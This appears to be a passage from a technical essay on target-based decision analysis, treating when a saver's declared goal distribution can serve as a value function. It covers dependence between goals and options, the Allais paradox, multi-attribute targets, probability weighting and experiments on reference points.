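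Paying the sales director for accuracy could make her declaration worse. Suppose her firm uses the squared scoring rule to pay her for reporting how likely a pump is to meet a customer's requirement, and she thinks the chance is 50%. If the requirement is too high for the pump, she will earn less commission, and an extra euro will be worth three times as much to her. Her best report is then 25%, because a low report pays more in the case where she values money most. If meeting the requirement also matters three times as much to her when the requirement is high, her report will match her choices exactly, and the firm will wrongly conclude that her stakes are constant.

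Honest declarations are even harder to secure when they affect the decision. Cowgill (2026), in *Contracting for Decision-Relevant Beliefs*, considers a manager who forecasts demand for a product and privately benefits if the firm expands its factory, perhaps because her budget would grow. The firm will observe demand whether or not it expands, so it can pay her for accuracy. Cowgill proves that if managers with at least two different private benefits could each hold any possible belief, then no scheme in which managers report only their beliefs can make honesty optimal for all of them and also let the decision depend on the report. This holds however small the difference in private benefits, because a payment that exactly cancels one manager's incentive to exaggerate will be wrong for a manager who wants the expansion slightly more.

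His theorem covers a yes-or-no decision with two states of demand, and it doesn't make every forecast worthless. But it is a problem for a firm that wants to ask a manager for a goal distribution and choose the option most likely to meet the goal. The firm can do better by also asking about her private benefit, although it may have to pay her more for honest answers to both questions. The retirement saver has no such conflict because she makes the decision herself.

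Dividing by g can't test the remaining assumption, that only success counts, because some set of stakes will account for any slope of u. One example is the saver who minds only the shortfall, each missing euro equally, and whose target has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 200. Dividing the slope of her value function by g gives a stake at 300 that is nearly three times the stake at 500 and more than five times the stake at 700. The adviser would wrongly report that she cares much less about high goals.

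The adviser can guard against this by asking about a known target: "Suppose you were certain that you needed 500. Would you rather end up with 450 or 300?" A saver who cares only about success has no preference, because both fall short. If she picks 450, as most people surely would, then near misses have some value to her, and the adviser has to find out how much before he can interpret the ratio as a stake.

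## When the goal depends on the options or has several parts

The saver's goal distribution can rank investments wrongly when the same rents and prices affect both the investments and her target. This can happen even if she cares only about meeting the target and values success equally whatever the target turns out to be.

### One goal, one fund and many success probabilities

Suppose the saver's target is equally likely to be €450,000 or €550,000, and a fund is equally likely to pay €500,000 or €600,000. The fund falls short only when it pays €500,000 and she needs €550,000. If the fund and the target are independent, that happens a quarter of the time, so her success probability is 0.75.

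The two distributions don't show how often that combination occurs. A fund that owns flats in her chosen town might pay 600 whenever high rents push her target to 550, so she would always succeed. A fund of long-term bonds might pay 500 in exactly those cases, so she would succeed only half the time overall. Her probability of success could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1, so an adviser who knew both distributions could not say whether the fund was as good as a sure 550 or no better than a sure 450.

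With normal distributions, the formula for success probability needs one more term. If X and T are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the variance of the gap between them is

variance of X + variance of T − 2ρ × (standard deviation of X) × (standard deviation of T)

The table applies this to a target with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100, and to two investments with a standard deviation of 150.

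| Correlation with the target | Investment with mean 550 | Investment with mean 450 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.591 | 0.409 |
| 0 | 0.609 | 0.391 |
| 0.5 | 0.647 | 0.353 |
| 0.9 | 0.750 | 0.250 |

When an investment rises and falls with the target, the gap between them varies less. This helps if the investment beats the target on average, but hurts if it falls short, because the saver then needs a large favourable swing to reach the target.

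### Separate goals for high and low inflation

Bordley and LiCalzi illustrate how a target can depend on the options with two share portfolios that earn the same nominal return, one when inflation is high and the other when it is low. If the target were independent of the portfolio, that return would be equally likely to meet it in both cases, which is implausible because money buys less after high inflation. They suggest that the agent state a separate target for each case.

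The saver might think high and low inflation equally likely and give these answers.

| | High inflation | Low inflation |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that 500 is enough | 30% | 70% |
| Chance that 600 is enough | 70% | 95% |
| First fund pays | 600 | 500 |
| Second fund pays | 500 | 600 |

The two funds have identical distributions. If the adviser averages her answers into one goal distribution, 500 has a 50% chance of being enough and 600 has an 82.5% chance, so both funds score 0.6625. But the first fund pays more when she needs more. To find its real success probability, the adviser works within each state and then averages:

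P(X ≥ T) = P(H) P(X ≥ T_H | H) + P(L) P(X ≥ T_L | L)

where H and L stand for high and low inflation, and T_H and T_L are the targets in each. The first fund scores 0.70 and the second 0.625.

If payments are uncertain within a state, the adviser also needs the distribution of X in that state. If X and T are independent once inflation is known, the ordinary calculation applies within each state. Otherwise the states are too coarse, and the adviser has to divide them further, perhaps by local rents.

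Bordley and LiCalzi think people will find it easier to give the probability that each sum meets their target in each state than to give its utility. Stating utilities would require comparing the value of 500 under high inflation with its value under low inflation, whereas probabilities are already on a common scale. The probabilities can replace utilities only if meeting the target matters equally to the person in both states.

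### Measuring outcomes in real terms

If inflation is the only link between the investment's outcome X and the target T, a change of units removes the dependence. Bordley and LiCalzi look for an increasing function h and a random quantity Y that make h(X) + Y independent of h(T) + Y. This change doesn't affect the probability of success. For sums of money, h is the logarithm and Y is minus the logarithm of the price level, so the saver compares her wealth and her target in today's money.

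Suppose her target in today's money is lognormal, with a median of 500 and a standard deviation of 0.2 on the log scale, and is independent of prices. The price level at retirement is also lognormal, with a median of 1.5 times today's and a standard deviation of 0.15 on the log scale. An index-linked bond will pay 550 in today's money. An ordinary bond will pay 825 in the money of her retirement year, which is worth 550 in today's money if prices rise by half.

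| Calculation | Index-linked bond | Ordinary bond |
|---|---|---|
| In today's money | 0.683 | 0.648 |
| In retirement-year money, assuming independence | 0.628 | 0.648 |

The second calculation ranks the bonds in the wrong order. In retirement-year money, the index-linked bond and the target both rise with prices, but the calculation treats them as independent. The ordinary bond's payment is fixed in that money, so it is independent of the target and its score is correct.

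Recoding works only if the real quantities are independent. If shares do well when her chosen town becomes fashionable, rents there may rise faster than other prices just as her portfolio grows, and correcting for general inflation won't remove all of the dependence. A local rent index might remove more of it. Bordley and LiCalzi see similar uses of recoding for firms whose goals follow the growth of their market, and for governments whose environmental rules follow trends in pollution.

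### Preferences that vary with the state

In the inflation example, a fund's score is the sum of two terms, one for each inflation state. U_H(x) is the probability that inflation is high and x is enough, and U_L(x) is the probability that inflation is low and x is enough. The first fund's score is U_H(600) + U_L(500) = 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.70.

Castagnoli and LiCalzi prove that preferences of this kind can always be represented by a target. Their main condition is Savage's *sure-thing principle*, which requires that if two options pay the same in some state, the agent's ranking of them doesn't depend on the size of that payment. Suppose her preferences are also continuous, she prefers more money, and at least three states matter to her. Then the principle is equivalent to ranking options by a sum of value functions, one for each state, and also to ranking them by their probability of meeting a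 random benchmark, which may depend on the state. With only two states, the proof needs an extra condition.

Ordinary expected utility is the special case in which the benchmark is independent, and it requires a stronger condition called *tradeoff consistency*. Roughly, if two improvements in pay are worth the same to the saver in one state, they must be worth the same in every other state. Her answers about inflation violate this condition. Under high inflation, going from 500 to 600 adds 0.20 to her score, more than the first 500 added. Under low inflation, it adds 0.125, much less than the 0.35 from the first 500.

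Under the theorem, a sure sum x scores U_H(x) + U_L(x), which equals G(x). Her declared goal distribution therefore gives only the sum of the two functions, but scoring a fund that pays different amounts in different states requires each function separately. G is still her value function for bets on events irrelevant to her target, such as a coin toss. So she could answer every standard gamble question as G predicts and still choose a fund that G ranks no higher than the alternatives.

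Castagnoli and LiCalzi also show that the probabilities in their representation are unique. But their proof sets each state's value function to zero at the worst outcome and treats its value at the best outcome as that state's probability. These probabilities therefore still mix her beliefs about inflation with how much money matters to her in each state.

### Goals that follow the outcome

People also revise their goals in the light of what they get. Bordley and LiCalzi describe an agent whose final target lies part of the way between the original target and the outcome. On a suitable scale,

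T = aX + (1 − a)T*

where T* is the original target, independent of X, and a is less than 1. The final target now depends on the option, but this does no harm. If the saver needed 500 and ends up with 400, an a of one half lowers her target to 450, and she still misses it. A target that moves part of the way towards an outcome never passes it, so X meets T exactly when X meets T*. This remains true if a differs from one outcome to the next.

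The adviser should therefore use the original target. Option B, the coin toss between 400 and 700, scores 0.568 under her original normal target. If the adviser instead collected her revised targets and treated them as independent of B, B would score 0.534.

The argument doesn't cover a saver who changes her target when she sees the options, before she knows what any of them will pay. If she states her goal before seeing the options, she gives her original target, but she may then choose according to the new one.

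### The Allais paradox

LiCalzi uses this second kind of revision to explain the *Allais paradox*, a departure from expected utility. In Kahneman and Tversky's version, 82% of participants chose a sure 2,400 over a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. In a second choice, 83% of the same group chose a 33% chance of 2,500 over a 34% chance of 2,400.

The second pair is the first with a 66% chance of 2,400 removed from both options. Under the sure-thing principle, that should not affect the choice. A target that stays the same for both pairs therefore can't produce the two majority choices, even if it varies with the state.

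LiCalzi lets the target depend on which pair of options is offered. The new distribution is a weighted average of the person's original goal distribution and the distributions of the two options. Putting weight on the sure 2,400 means giving extra probability to a target of exactly 2,400. He starts from a uniform target between 0 and 2,500, which alone would make the person risk neutral. The table shows how each option in the first pair does against each component of the average.

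| Where the target comes from | Chance that the gamble meets it | Chance that the sure 2,400 meets it |
|---|---|---|
| The original goal | 0.9636 | 0.96 |
| The sure 2,400 | 0.99 | 1 |
| The gamble | 0.7723 | 0.67 |

If the gamble gets no weight and the sure sum gets weight w, the sure sum ranks higher when 0.01w exceeds 0.0036(1 − w), that is, when w is above about 0.265. A shift of roughly 27% towards the sure option is therefore enough to explain the majority choice. Prospect theory attributes this choice to people exaggerating the 1% chance of getting nothing. LiCalzi considers his explanation closer to the usual intuition that the certainty of 2,400 attracts people.

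His account also fits the majority choices in three other pairs. In the second pair, the same kind of weight on the 34% chance of 2,400 leaves the 2,500 ahead as long as the weight is below about 0.51. Another of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments offered a choice between a sure 3,000 and an 80% chance of 4,000, then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. Most people took the sure 3,000 and then the 20% chance of 4,000. With a uniform target up to 4,000, any weight between 0.2 and 0.5 on the option with the smaller prize gives both choices. A single weight anywhere from 0.27 to 0.5 therefore reproduces all four majority choices.

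LiCalzi's explanation fails on long shots. Offered a 0.1% chance of 6,000 or a 0.2% chance of 3,000, 73% of people took the chance of 6,000. Weight on the smaller prize favors the option most people rejected, so LiCalzi has to give the larger prize more than twice as much weight, plus a constant that depends on the person's risk aversion. That constant can be large. If someone thinks 3,000 has a 51% chance of being enough, instead of the 50% that goes with risk neutrality, over 95% of the weight must go to the 0.1% chance of 6,000 before she prefers it. It is hard to believe that such a small prospect could replace nearly all of her original goal.

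The explanation of the first pair is also sensitive to its assumptions. LiCalzi gives the gamble no weight, but giving it 5% would raise the weight needed on the sure sum from 27% to 63%. If the gamble's weight were above about 9%, no weight on the sure sum would be enough. He also needs the extra probability to fall exactly on 2,400. If it were spread evenly over a narrow range around 2,400, the sure sum would meet half of the targets in that range and the gamble 66%, so the revision would favour the gamble.

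When people chose between a sure loss of 3,000 and an 80% chance of losing 4,000, 92% gambled. LiCalzi accounts for this by assuming that exactly meeting the target counts as success for gains but as failure for losses.

An analyst who can choose the weights after seeing the choice will learn little from a declared goal. Under the saver's normal target, option A, a sure 520, leads B by 0.579 to 0.568. A target taken from A's distribution favours A by 1 to 0.5, and one taken from B's favours B by 0.75 to 0.5. Putting just over 4% of the weight on B's target reverses the ranking, and adding weight to A's restores it, so the declaration is compatible with either choice. Every version of the model still forbids choosing a dominated option, but that is true for any goal. LiCalzi acknowledges that his updating rule "offers many degrees of freedom". The rule makes real predictions only if the analyst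 fixes the weights beforehand, for example by estimating them from one pair of options and applying them to others.

### Goals with several parts

Suppose the retirement saver wants to live close to her daughter as well as have enough money, and a savings plan gives her a 60% chance of having enough money and a 70% chance of finding a flat close enough. Less travel time is better, so an outcome succeeds when it is at or below her limit. Yan, Huynh and colleagues (2013) handle goals where less is better by using 1 − G in place of G in *Non-additive multi-attribute fuzzy target-oriented decision analysis*.

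She gets the money 60% of the time and the flat 70% of the time, so she could get both anywhere from 30% to 60% of the time. It's 30% if she never misses both, and 60% if she gets the flat whenever she gets the money.

| How the two successes are related | Chance of both | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| As opposed as possible | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 0.42 | 0.88 |
| As closely linked as possible | 0.60 | 0.70 |

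To get the missing probability, we can ask her, "If you knew the money would be enough, how likely would you be to find a flat close to your daughter?" If she says 80%, the chance of both is 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.48.

The adviser also has to know whether she needs both parts or either one is enough. Engineers make the same distinction between a series system, which fails if any component fails, and a parallel system, which works as long as one component does. Bordley and LiCalzi propose borrowing engineers' event trees, which can represent more complicated combinations. In their example, a house is worth buying if its price is reasonable, or if both its location and its facilities are good enough. If these three conditions have independent chances of 50%, 60% and 70%, the probability that the house is worth buying is 0.5 + 0.42 − 0.21, or 0.71. It would be 0.21 if the buyer needed all three and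 0.94 if any one were enough.

People in an organisation may disagree about the tree itself. In a hypothetical example from Bordley and LiCalzi, a finance officer thinks acceptable performance depends only on profit, an operations officer only on innovation, and a sales officer only on market share. If all three want the firm to prosper in the long run, they can argue about which of these prosperity requires. Bordley and LiCalzi expect this to be easier than settling a dispute about values, though they report no test.

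### One outcome for several people

The choice between "all" and "any" also affects attitudes to risk. Suppose two partners will live on the same savings and have independent targets with distributions G₁ and G₂. Savings of x meet both targets with probability G₁(x)G₂(x), and at least one with probability 1 − (1 − G₁(x))(1 − G₂(x)). Bordley and LiCalzi offer these as two principles of fairness for a group.

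Suppose each partner's target is exponentially distributed, with a mean 100 thousand euros above some minimum. Each partner alone then has an absolute risk aversion of 0.01 per thousand euros. If meeting either partner's target is enough, the couple's risk aversion is 0.02, because the individual rates add up. Bordley and LiCalzi connect this with experiments on group polarisation, in which groups take more extreme positions than their members do.

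If the savings must satisfy both partners, the couple becomes risk seeking over small sums. Having 50 above the minimum satisfies both with probability 0.155, while a coin toss between nothing and 100 above the minimum satisfies both with probability 0.200, so they prefer the toss, although each would decline it alone. The couple's value function is S-shaped, changing from convex to concave at about 69 above the minimum.

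The result depends on the two targets being independent. If the same rents determined both targets and they were always equal, the couple would choose as each partner does, whether they needed to meet one target or both.

### When partial success has some value

Most people would put some value on meeting one part of a goal and missing another. Bordley and Kirkwood (2004), in *Multiattribute Preference Analysis with Performance Targets*, allow for this. As Yan and colleagues explain their definition, a person is target-oriented over several attributes if the value of an outcome depends only on which targets it meets. With two targets, set the value of meeting both to 1 and of meeting neither to 0, and let v₁ and v₂ be the values of meeting only the first or only the second. The value of an option is then

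v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + (1 − v₁ − v₂)P₁₂

where P₁ and P₂ are the chances of meeting each target and P₁₂ is the chance of meeting both.

If the saver values the money alone at 0.5 and the flat alone at 0.2, her plan is worth 0.44 + 0.3P₁₂, which is between 0.53 and 0.62. She benefits when the two successes occur together, because each adds more value when she also has the other. If the values were 0.8 and 0.7, either part alone would nearly be enough, and the plan would be worth 0.97 − 0.5P₁₂. She would then prefer one part to succeed when the other fails. When v₁ and v₂ add up to 1, the P₁₂ term vanishes, and the separate goal distributions are enough to value the plan, however the two successes depend on each other.

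The targets for different attributes can depend on one another, and so can an option's performance on those attributes. Tsetlin and Winkler (2007), in *Decision Making with Multiattribute Performance Targets*, model both kinds of dependence and work out when more dependence is beneficial. They mention new products, where a firm's targets for cost, quality and features might be the best that competitors achieve. A rival that spends heavily on development could raise the quality and features targets together.

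With N targets there are 2^N combinations, and the analyst must find the value of all but two. Yan and colleagues work through a product with 17 attributes, which would require 131,070 values, not counting any joint probabilities. Bordley and Kirkwood avoid this in a product-development problem by adding the values of the separate targets, so 17 attributes would need only 17 weights.

Yan and colleagues keep some interaction by using a single extra parameter to derive the value of every combination. They assume that the targets are independent, but their final formula, called a *Choquet integral*, doesn't match that assumption. For a saver who needs both the money and the flat, it gives the smaller of the two chances, 0.6, whereas independence gives their product, 0.42. The formula is correct only if the successes are as closely linked as possible. Fantozzi and Spizzichino (2014), in *Multi-attribute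 target-based utilities and extensions of fuzzy measures*, make the dependence explicit with a *copula*, a function that combines separate distributions into a joint one.

### Value functions that no set of targets can represent

An analyst can rescale a bounded value function for money into a goal distribution. Tsetlin and Winkler (2006), in *On Equivalent Target-Oriented Formulations for Multiattribute Utility*, show that this can fail when there are several attributes. Some multiattribute value functions are not joint cumulative distributions, and some have no target-oriented form at all. Both forms exist for certain well-known classes of functions, but Tsetlin and Winkler advise more caution in assuming that a function is a joint cumulative distribution than in assuming that it has a target-oriented form.

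A joint cumulative distribution gives the probability that an outcome meets every target, so it must be zero when any attribute is at a level that cannot be enough. *An information theory for preferences* (Abbas, 2003) calls value functions with this property *attribute dominance* functions. A saver who gives the money alone a value of 0.5 doesn't have such a function, since she still gains something when the flat is certain to be too far away. Her preferences fit the more general target-oriented formula, which can assign value to meeting only some of the targets.

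That formula also limits how two attributes can interact. Raising both together may add more or less value than the sum of what each would add alone. In the formula, this difference equals 1 − v₁ − v₂ times the probability that both targets lie in the ranges the improvements cover. Since 1 − v₁ − v₂ is constant and a probability can't be negative, the difference can't be positive in some ranges and negative in others.

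Some reasonable preferences break this rule. Suppose someone scores income and free time at three levels. Low levels of both score 0, raising either one to medium scores 0.1, and raising both scores 0.5, because a holiday takes both money and time. From there, raising either one to high brings the score to 0.8 and raising both brings it to 1, because a rich person can pay others to do her chores and so gains less from extra time. The two improvements reinforce each other between low and medium but partly replace each other between medium and high. No targets for income and free time can reproduce these scores, even if the targets depend on each other.

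The difficulty affects an analyst who starts from a value function and looks for targets. An analyst who starts from the saver's declaration can still calculate a value function, but needs a separate goal distribution for each part, the joint distribution of the saver's targets, and the value she puts on each combination.

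## Testing the recovered function against choices

Once an adviser has turned the saver's declaration into a value function, he can test it against her choices. Her declared goal, with a mean of 500,000 euros and a standard deviation of 100,000, predicts how she will rank any options with known odds and which sure sum she would accept in place of each. If the declaration missed something, some of these predictions will fail, and which ones fail gives clues to the cause.

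### Predictions before choices

The adviser should write down his predictions before she chooses. The choice between option A, the sure 520, and option B, the coin toss between 400 and 700, is a poor test because their success probabilities differ by only about one percentage point. He needs choices where the declared curve gives one option a clearly higher chance of success. For example, she should prefer a coin toss between 300 and 500 to a sure 400. But she should prefer a sure 600, which has an 84% chance of being enough, to a coin toss between 500 and 700, which has a 74% chance. Someone who was risk averse at every level of wealth would take the sure sum both times.

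The odds should come from coins or dice, so that her opinions about markets don't affect her choices and she learns nothing about rents from the outcome.

On another day, and without mentioning the goal, the adviser measures her value function separately. He offers her a choice between a coin toss and a sure sum, then adjusts the sum until she is indifferent. He can compare the resulting certainty equivalents directly with the predicted ones. If he compares the two curves instead, he has to rescale both to run from 0 to 1 over the same range of outcomes.

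He should also ask some questions twice to see how consistent her answers are. In *Searching for the Reference Point*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and Spinu (2020) repeated five choices between gambles and found that people gave the same answer 68.7% of the time. If every answer has the same chance of departing from a person's settled preference, this rate implies a chance of about 19%. Even a perfect value function would then predict only about 81% of her choices.

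A few questions should include a dominated option, one that is worse whatever the goal, because choosing it suggests confusion or inattention. Of the 139 people in that experiment, 108 chose the better option in both such questions, 27 in one and 4 in neither.

### Reading the mismatches

The table shows the sure sums that the saver would accept in place of three coin tosses, under different accounts of her choices.

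| What governs her choices | 300 or 500 | 300 or 700 | 500 or 700 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The declared goal | 436 | 500 | 564 |
| A goal with a standard deviation of 150 | 419 | 500 | 581 |
| A goal with a mean of 480 | 430 | 483 | 558 |
| The declared goal, but only the size of the shortfall matters | 386 | 409 | 548 |
| The declared goal, but the better outcome of a coin toss gets a weight of 0.435 | 426 | 484 | 555 |

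In the second row, the declared curve is too steep in the middle. She may have been overconfident about her goal, or her stated uncertainty may be accurate and she gives herself partial credit for near misses. Both explanations predict exactly the same answers, so more coin tosses won't separate them, but asking how she would feel about different shortfalls from a known target might. If her choices instead imply a steeper curve than the declared one, the adviser may have collected her goal in a format that spread the probability too widely, such as counters in bins.

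The third row shows a shifted curve. She may have told the adviser how much she would like instead of how much would be enough, or exaggerated her needs. The curve would also shift this way if meeting a high target mattered less to her than meeting a low one. A stake that falls by 18% for every extra 100,000 euros of need produces exactly this shift when the goal is normally distributed.

The answers in the fourth row don't match the curvature of the recovered function. They are all below the average of the coin toss, so she is risk averse throughout, but her declared goal implies that she would seek risk below 500. A normally distributed goal could produce this pattern only if it were centred at 300 or lower. Because that is so far from her stated 500, the adviser should first ask whether the size of a shortfall matters to her.

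Emotions may also affect the curvature. *Reference Point Theory* (Mellers and Yin, 2023) reports three studies in which people's feelings about a reference point helped predict their risky choices. People who felt good about it were frequently loss averse, and people who felt bad about it often cared more about gains. Two savers with identical goal distributions might therefore choose differently because one is unhappy with her current position.

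### Distorted probabilities

The last row of the table involves *probability weighting*, in which people act as if the odds differed from the stated ones. They usually give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to moderate and large ones. A common formula, due to the economist Drazen Prelec, is

w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^γ)

where γ = 1 means no distortion. In the versions of their model that allowed weighting, Baillon and colleagues estimated γ at between 0.40 and 0.60. With γ = 0.5, a 50% chance gets a weight of 0.435 and a 5% chance gets about 0.18. In *rank-dependent* theories, the better outcome of a two-outcome gamble gets the weight w(p) and the worse outcome gets the rest.

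The effect on the saver's choice depends on which probability she distorts.

| What she distorts | Value of A | Value of B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.579 | 0.568 |
| The whole success probability | 0.478 | 0.471 |
| The chance that each sum is enough | 0.478 | 0.558 |
| The option's own probabilities | 0.579 | 0.515 |

In the second row, she calculates each option's success probability correctly and then distorts the result. Any increasing distortion keeps the options in the same order and leaves every certainty equivalent unchanged, so her choices can't reveal it, and the declared goal still predicts them.

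In the third row, she distorts the probability that a sum would be enough, then averages over the option's outcomes. Her value function becomes w(G(x)), which is the cumulative distribution of a different goal, and she now prefers B. The adviser can't tell from her choices alone whether she misstated her goal or stated it accurately and then acted on a distorted version.

In the fourth row, she distorts the option's own odds. This can change her ranking only because she is unsure of her target. If she knew it exactly, each option would be a single chance of success, and distorting those chances would keep the options in the same order.

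*A duality between utility transforms and probability distortions* (Chambers, Liu and Wang, 2025) gives a precise way to separate the third row from the fourth. A *utility transform* changes the outcomes and keeps their probabilities, as when the saver replaces each sum of money with its chance of being enough. A *probability distortion* changes the cumulative probabilities and keeps the outcomes. The paper proves that a transformation is a probability distortion exactly when applying it before or after any continuous, increasing utility transform gives the same result. Likewise, a transformation is a utility transform exactly when applying it before or after any probability distortion gives the same result.

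The adviser therefore doesn't need to know whether the saver distorts the odds before or after she converts money into chances of success. The theorem also implies that a distortion works the same way on any scale of outcomes. If she has one stable weighting function, he could measure it with small gambles unrelated to retirement and then allow for it in her larger choices. The theorem doesn't establish that people have such a function, which is an empirical question.

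An analyst who ignores probability weighting may infer the wrong goal. In the table of coin tosses, the answers under probability weighting are within about 4,000 euros of the answers under a goal with a mean of 480. Weighting and the lower goal can also lead to the same choice, even when it contradicts the declared goal. Under the declared goal, B is worth 0.568 and a sure 510 is worth 0.540. Someone with that goal who distorts the odds values B at only 0.515 and takes the 510, as would someone with the lower goal.

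An adviser can distinguish a lower goal from probability weighting by changing the odds, but not by asking only about coin tosses. Suppose the adviser offers her a 5% chance of 700 and otherwise 300. This gamble is worth a certain 353 under the declared goal and 342 under the lower goal. With probability weighting it is worth 413, because she exaggerates the small chance of 700.

LiCalzi points out that the 1979 version of prospect theory requires its weighting function to have five properties that no continuous function can have together. He also objects that nobody has explained what the probability weights represent. Instead of using weights, he explains the Allais paradox by letting the target change with the options. Probability weights and a changing target can explain the same choices, so an adviser also has to check whether the client's answers depend on which options she sees.

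### Questions that create a reference point

The standard way to measure a value function may change people's answers. Baillon and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people compared a sure amount with a gamble and treated the sure amount as their reference point. In one medical study that asked people to think aloud, they most often reasoned that they could gain some years of life if the gamble went well, or lose some if it didn't.

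Suppose the saver reasons this way and minds losses 2.34 times as much as equal gains, the estimate from Baillon and colleagues' experiment. The adviser asks what chance of getting 700 would make a gamble between 700 and 300 as good as a sure 500. She will say 70%, but her declared goal predicts 50%. If he overlooks the effect of his question, he will conclude that she overstated her goal or is much more risk averse than her declaration implied.

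He can avoid offering a sure sum by asking her to compare two gambles. He might ask, "How large must X be for a coin toss between X and 300 to be as good as a coin toss between 420 and 400?" If she acts on the declared goal, she will say 461. He then replaces the 420 with 461 and asks again, substituting her latest answer each time. Her next four answers should be 496, 530, 569 and 623.

If w is the weight she gives to the better outcome of a coin toss, her first answer x satisfies

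w u(x) + (1 − w) u(300) = w u(420) + (1 − w) u(400)

and therefore

u(x) − u(420) = ((1 − w)/w) × (u(400) − u(300))

The right-hand side stays the same at every step, so each answer raises her value by the same amount, whatever w is. Economists call this the *tradeoff method*. To test the declaration, the adviser checks whether the declared goal puts equal probability in each gap between her answers. Without weighting, each gap contains about 14%. If w is 0.435, her answers become 472, 516, 565 and 639, but the gaps still contain equal probability, about 18% each. If her goal is 20 lower than declared and she doesn't distort the odds, the gaps contain 16%, 18%, 19% and 22%.

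The method also keeps one possible reference point fixed, because the largest sum that either gamble guarantees is always 400. But errors accumulate, since each answer becomes part of the next question. The gaps for the lower goal are so nearly equal that a few careless answers could hide the difference.

To find out whether her preferences change with the menu, the adviser can add a third option to the same two gambles and ask her to choose again. If her choice changes, he can ask her to state her goal again. If the goal has changed too and predicts the new choice, this suggests that she revised it when she saw the options. If the goal is unchanged, a shift in her reference point is more likely. But people may adjust a stated goal to justify a choice they have just made, so he should ask half of his clients for the new goal before they choose again.

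### Experiments on goals and aspiration levels

In *Goals as reference points* (1999), Heath, Larrick and Wu give some of the best-known evidence that goals affect how people value outcomes. They argue that a goal acts as a reference point, and that people value outcomes around it as prospect theory describes. In one of their problems, which Collins reproduces in *Reference dependence*, Sally and Trish usually do 25 sit-ups, until one day Sally sets herself a goal. Judgements about people in stories can show that a goal changes how a result feels, but they are weaker evidence of how someone would choose between investments.

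People may also have several goals for the same money. *Savings subgoals and reference points* gives the example of someone who wants $3,000 for a used car and sets a subgoal of saving $60 a week. If the weekly subgoal is the reference point, a distribution over the final sum will not predict this week's choices.

Payne, Laughhunn and Crum (1980), in *Translation of Gambles and Aspiration Level Effects in Risky Choice Behavior*, asked people to choose between pairs of gambles with equal averages, then shifted every outcome in a pair up or down by the same amount. The table shows one pair from their first experiment, with 30 students.

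| Change to every outcome | Wide gamble | Narrow gamble | Chose the wide gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 30 dollars | 50% chance of 74, 10% of 30, 40% of −25 | 30% chance of 40, 50% of 30, 20% of 15 | 17% |
| None | 50% chance of 44, 10% of 0, 40% of −55 | 30% chance of 10, 50% of 0, 20% of −15 | 37% |
| Subtract 30 dollars | 50% chance of 14, 10% of −30, 40% of −85 | 30% chance of −20, 50% of −30, 20% of −45 | 67% |

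Most students avoided the wide gamble when the narrow one could not lead to a loss, and chose the wide gamble when the narrow one could not lead to a gain. Payne and colleagues found the same pattern with 42 undergraduates and with 84 managers in European firms, who imagined the outcomes in units of 100,000 dollars. Across the three experiments, they compared 660 pairs of responses in which outcomes crossing zero should have changed the choice. People switched in the predicted direction in 319 pairs, switched in the opposite direction in 42, and chose the same gamble both times in the other 299.

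An S-shaped value function centred near zero can produce these reversals, but one that is concave everywhere can't. A fixed goal of zero also predicts the majority choice in every row of the table, but it fails on another pair of gambles from the same experiment. After the researchers subtracted 30 dollars, 80% of the students chose a gamble with a 40% chance of winning something over one with a 50% chance. The gamble they chose had a larger prize and a smaller worst loss, so the amounts evidently mattered as well as the chance of success.

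The students received an hourly wage or course credit, so their gains and losses were hypothetical. Payne and colleagues also assumed that everyone's aspiration level was zero, and told the managers that their decisions would be judged against a return of zero. They mention measuring each person's aspiration level as an alternative, but did not do so.

A stricter test is to check for a jump in the value function. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, add the overall probabilities of success and failure to an expected utility model. They show that this model is equivalent to expected utility with a value function that is discontinuous at the aspiration level. If that level is zero, raising an outcome from just below zero to just above it should matter far more than an equally small change elsewhere.

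*No aspiration to win?* (Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven, 2015) used this discontinuity to test for an aspiration level at zero in two experiments, and found no support for one with either simple or complex lotteries. This result is consistent with the earlier reversals, which require only a value function that bends differently above and below zero, and with the saver's smooth goal distribution, which has no jump. It suggests that researchers shouldn't assume everyone's goal is to avoid a loss.

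Many people seem to ignore a goal even when an experimenter sets it. In *Risk Preference and Aspiration Level*, Schneider asked 89 people to rank six lotteries under different payment rules. In one condition, anyone who averaged at least 80 dollars on three preferred lotteries won 2 dollars. In another, only the two people with the largest winnings got prizes, of 15 and 5 dollars. Slightly more than half became more risk averse under the first rule and risk seeking under the second. The rest did not respond to the rules at all. Some people may have thought the small prizes weren't worth the effort.

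### Which reference points people use

Baillon and colleagues inferred people's reference points from their choices. They gave 139 students and employees at a university in Moldova 70 choices between gambles, with a one-in-three chance of playing one of them for real money. The largest prizes were about a week's salary. They estimated how likely each person was to be using each of six rules for setting the reference point.

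| Rule for the reference point | Estimated share of people |
|---|---|
| The status quo | 30% |
| The largest sum that either option guarantees | 30% |
| The whole gamble, with each outcome compared with the others | 20% |
| The smaller of the two options' best outcomes | 10% |
| The gamble's average | 6% |
| The most likely outcome | 1% |

The second rule matters most to the adviser. A saver who follows it has a reference point of 520 when she compares A with B, but 450 when she compares B with a sure 450. If her value function shifts with her reference point, no single goal distribution can predict both choices.

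These figures don't show how many people use goals, because goals weren't among the six rules. Baillon and colleagues considered only rules that an analyst can apply from the outcomes and probabilities alone, so they left out goals and aspirations, which people have to report themselves. They found it reassuring that their rules predicted about 70% of choices left out of the estimation, roughly the rate at which people repeated their own answers. But a perfect model should exceed the repeat rate, because its predictions contain no random error, while both of a person's answers can. With equal error rates, it would reach the 81% calculated earlier, so another rule might have improved the predictions.

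*Aspirations as reference points* comes closest to testing declared goals. In its experiment, 172 people stated a personal aspiration level and then made six risky choices in sequence. The aspiration level was their main reference point in the early choices, but their starting wealth became more important later. An adviser who asks for a goal once and tests it against a client's choices over several years might therefore find that it stops predicting them, even if the client was sincere and has never withdrawn it.

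Each person in that experiment gave a single goal level, so the results can't show whether the spread or skew of a goal distribution predicts a person's attitude to risk. None of these experiments compares a whole declared distribution with the same people's choices. The claim that a value function can be inferred from such a distribution therefore appears not to have been tested directly.
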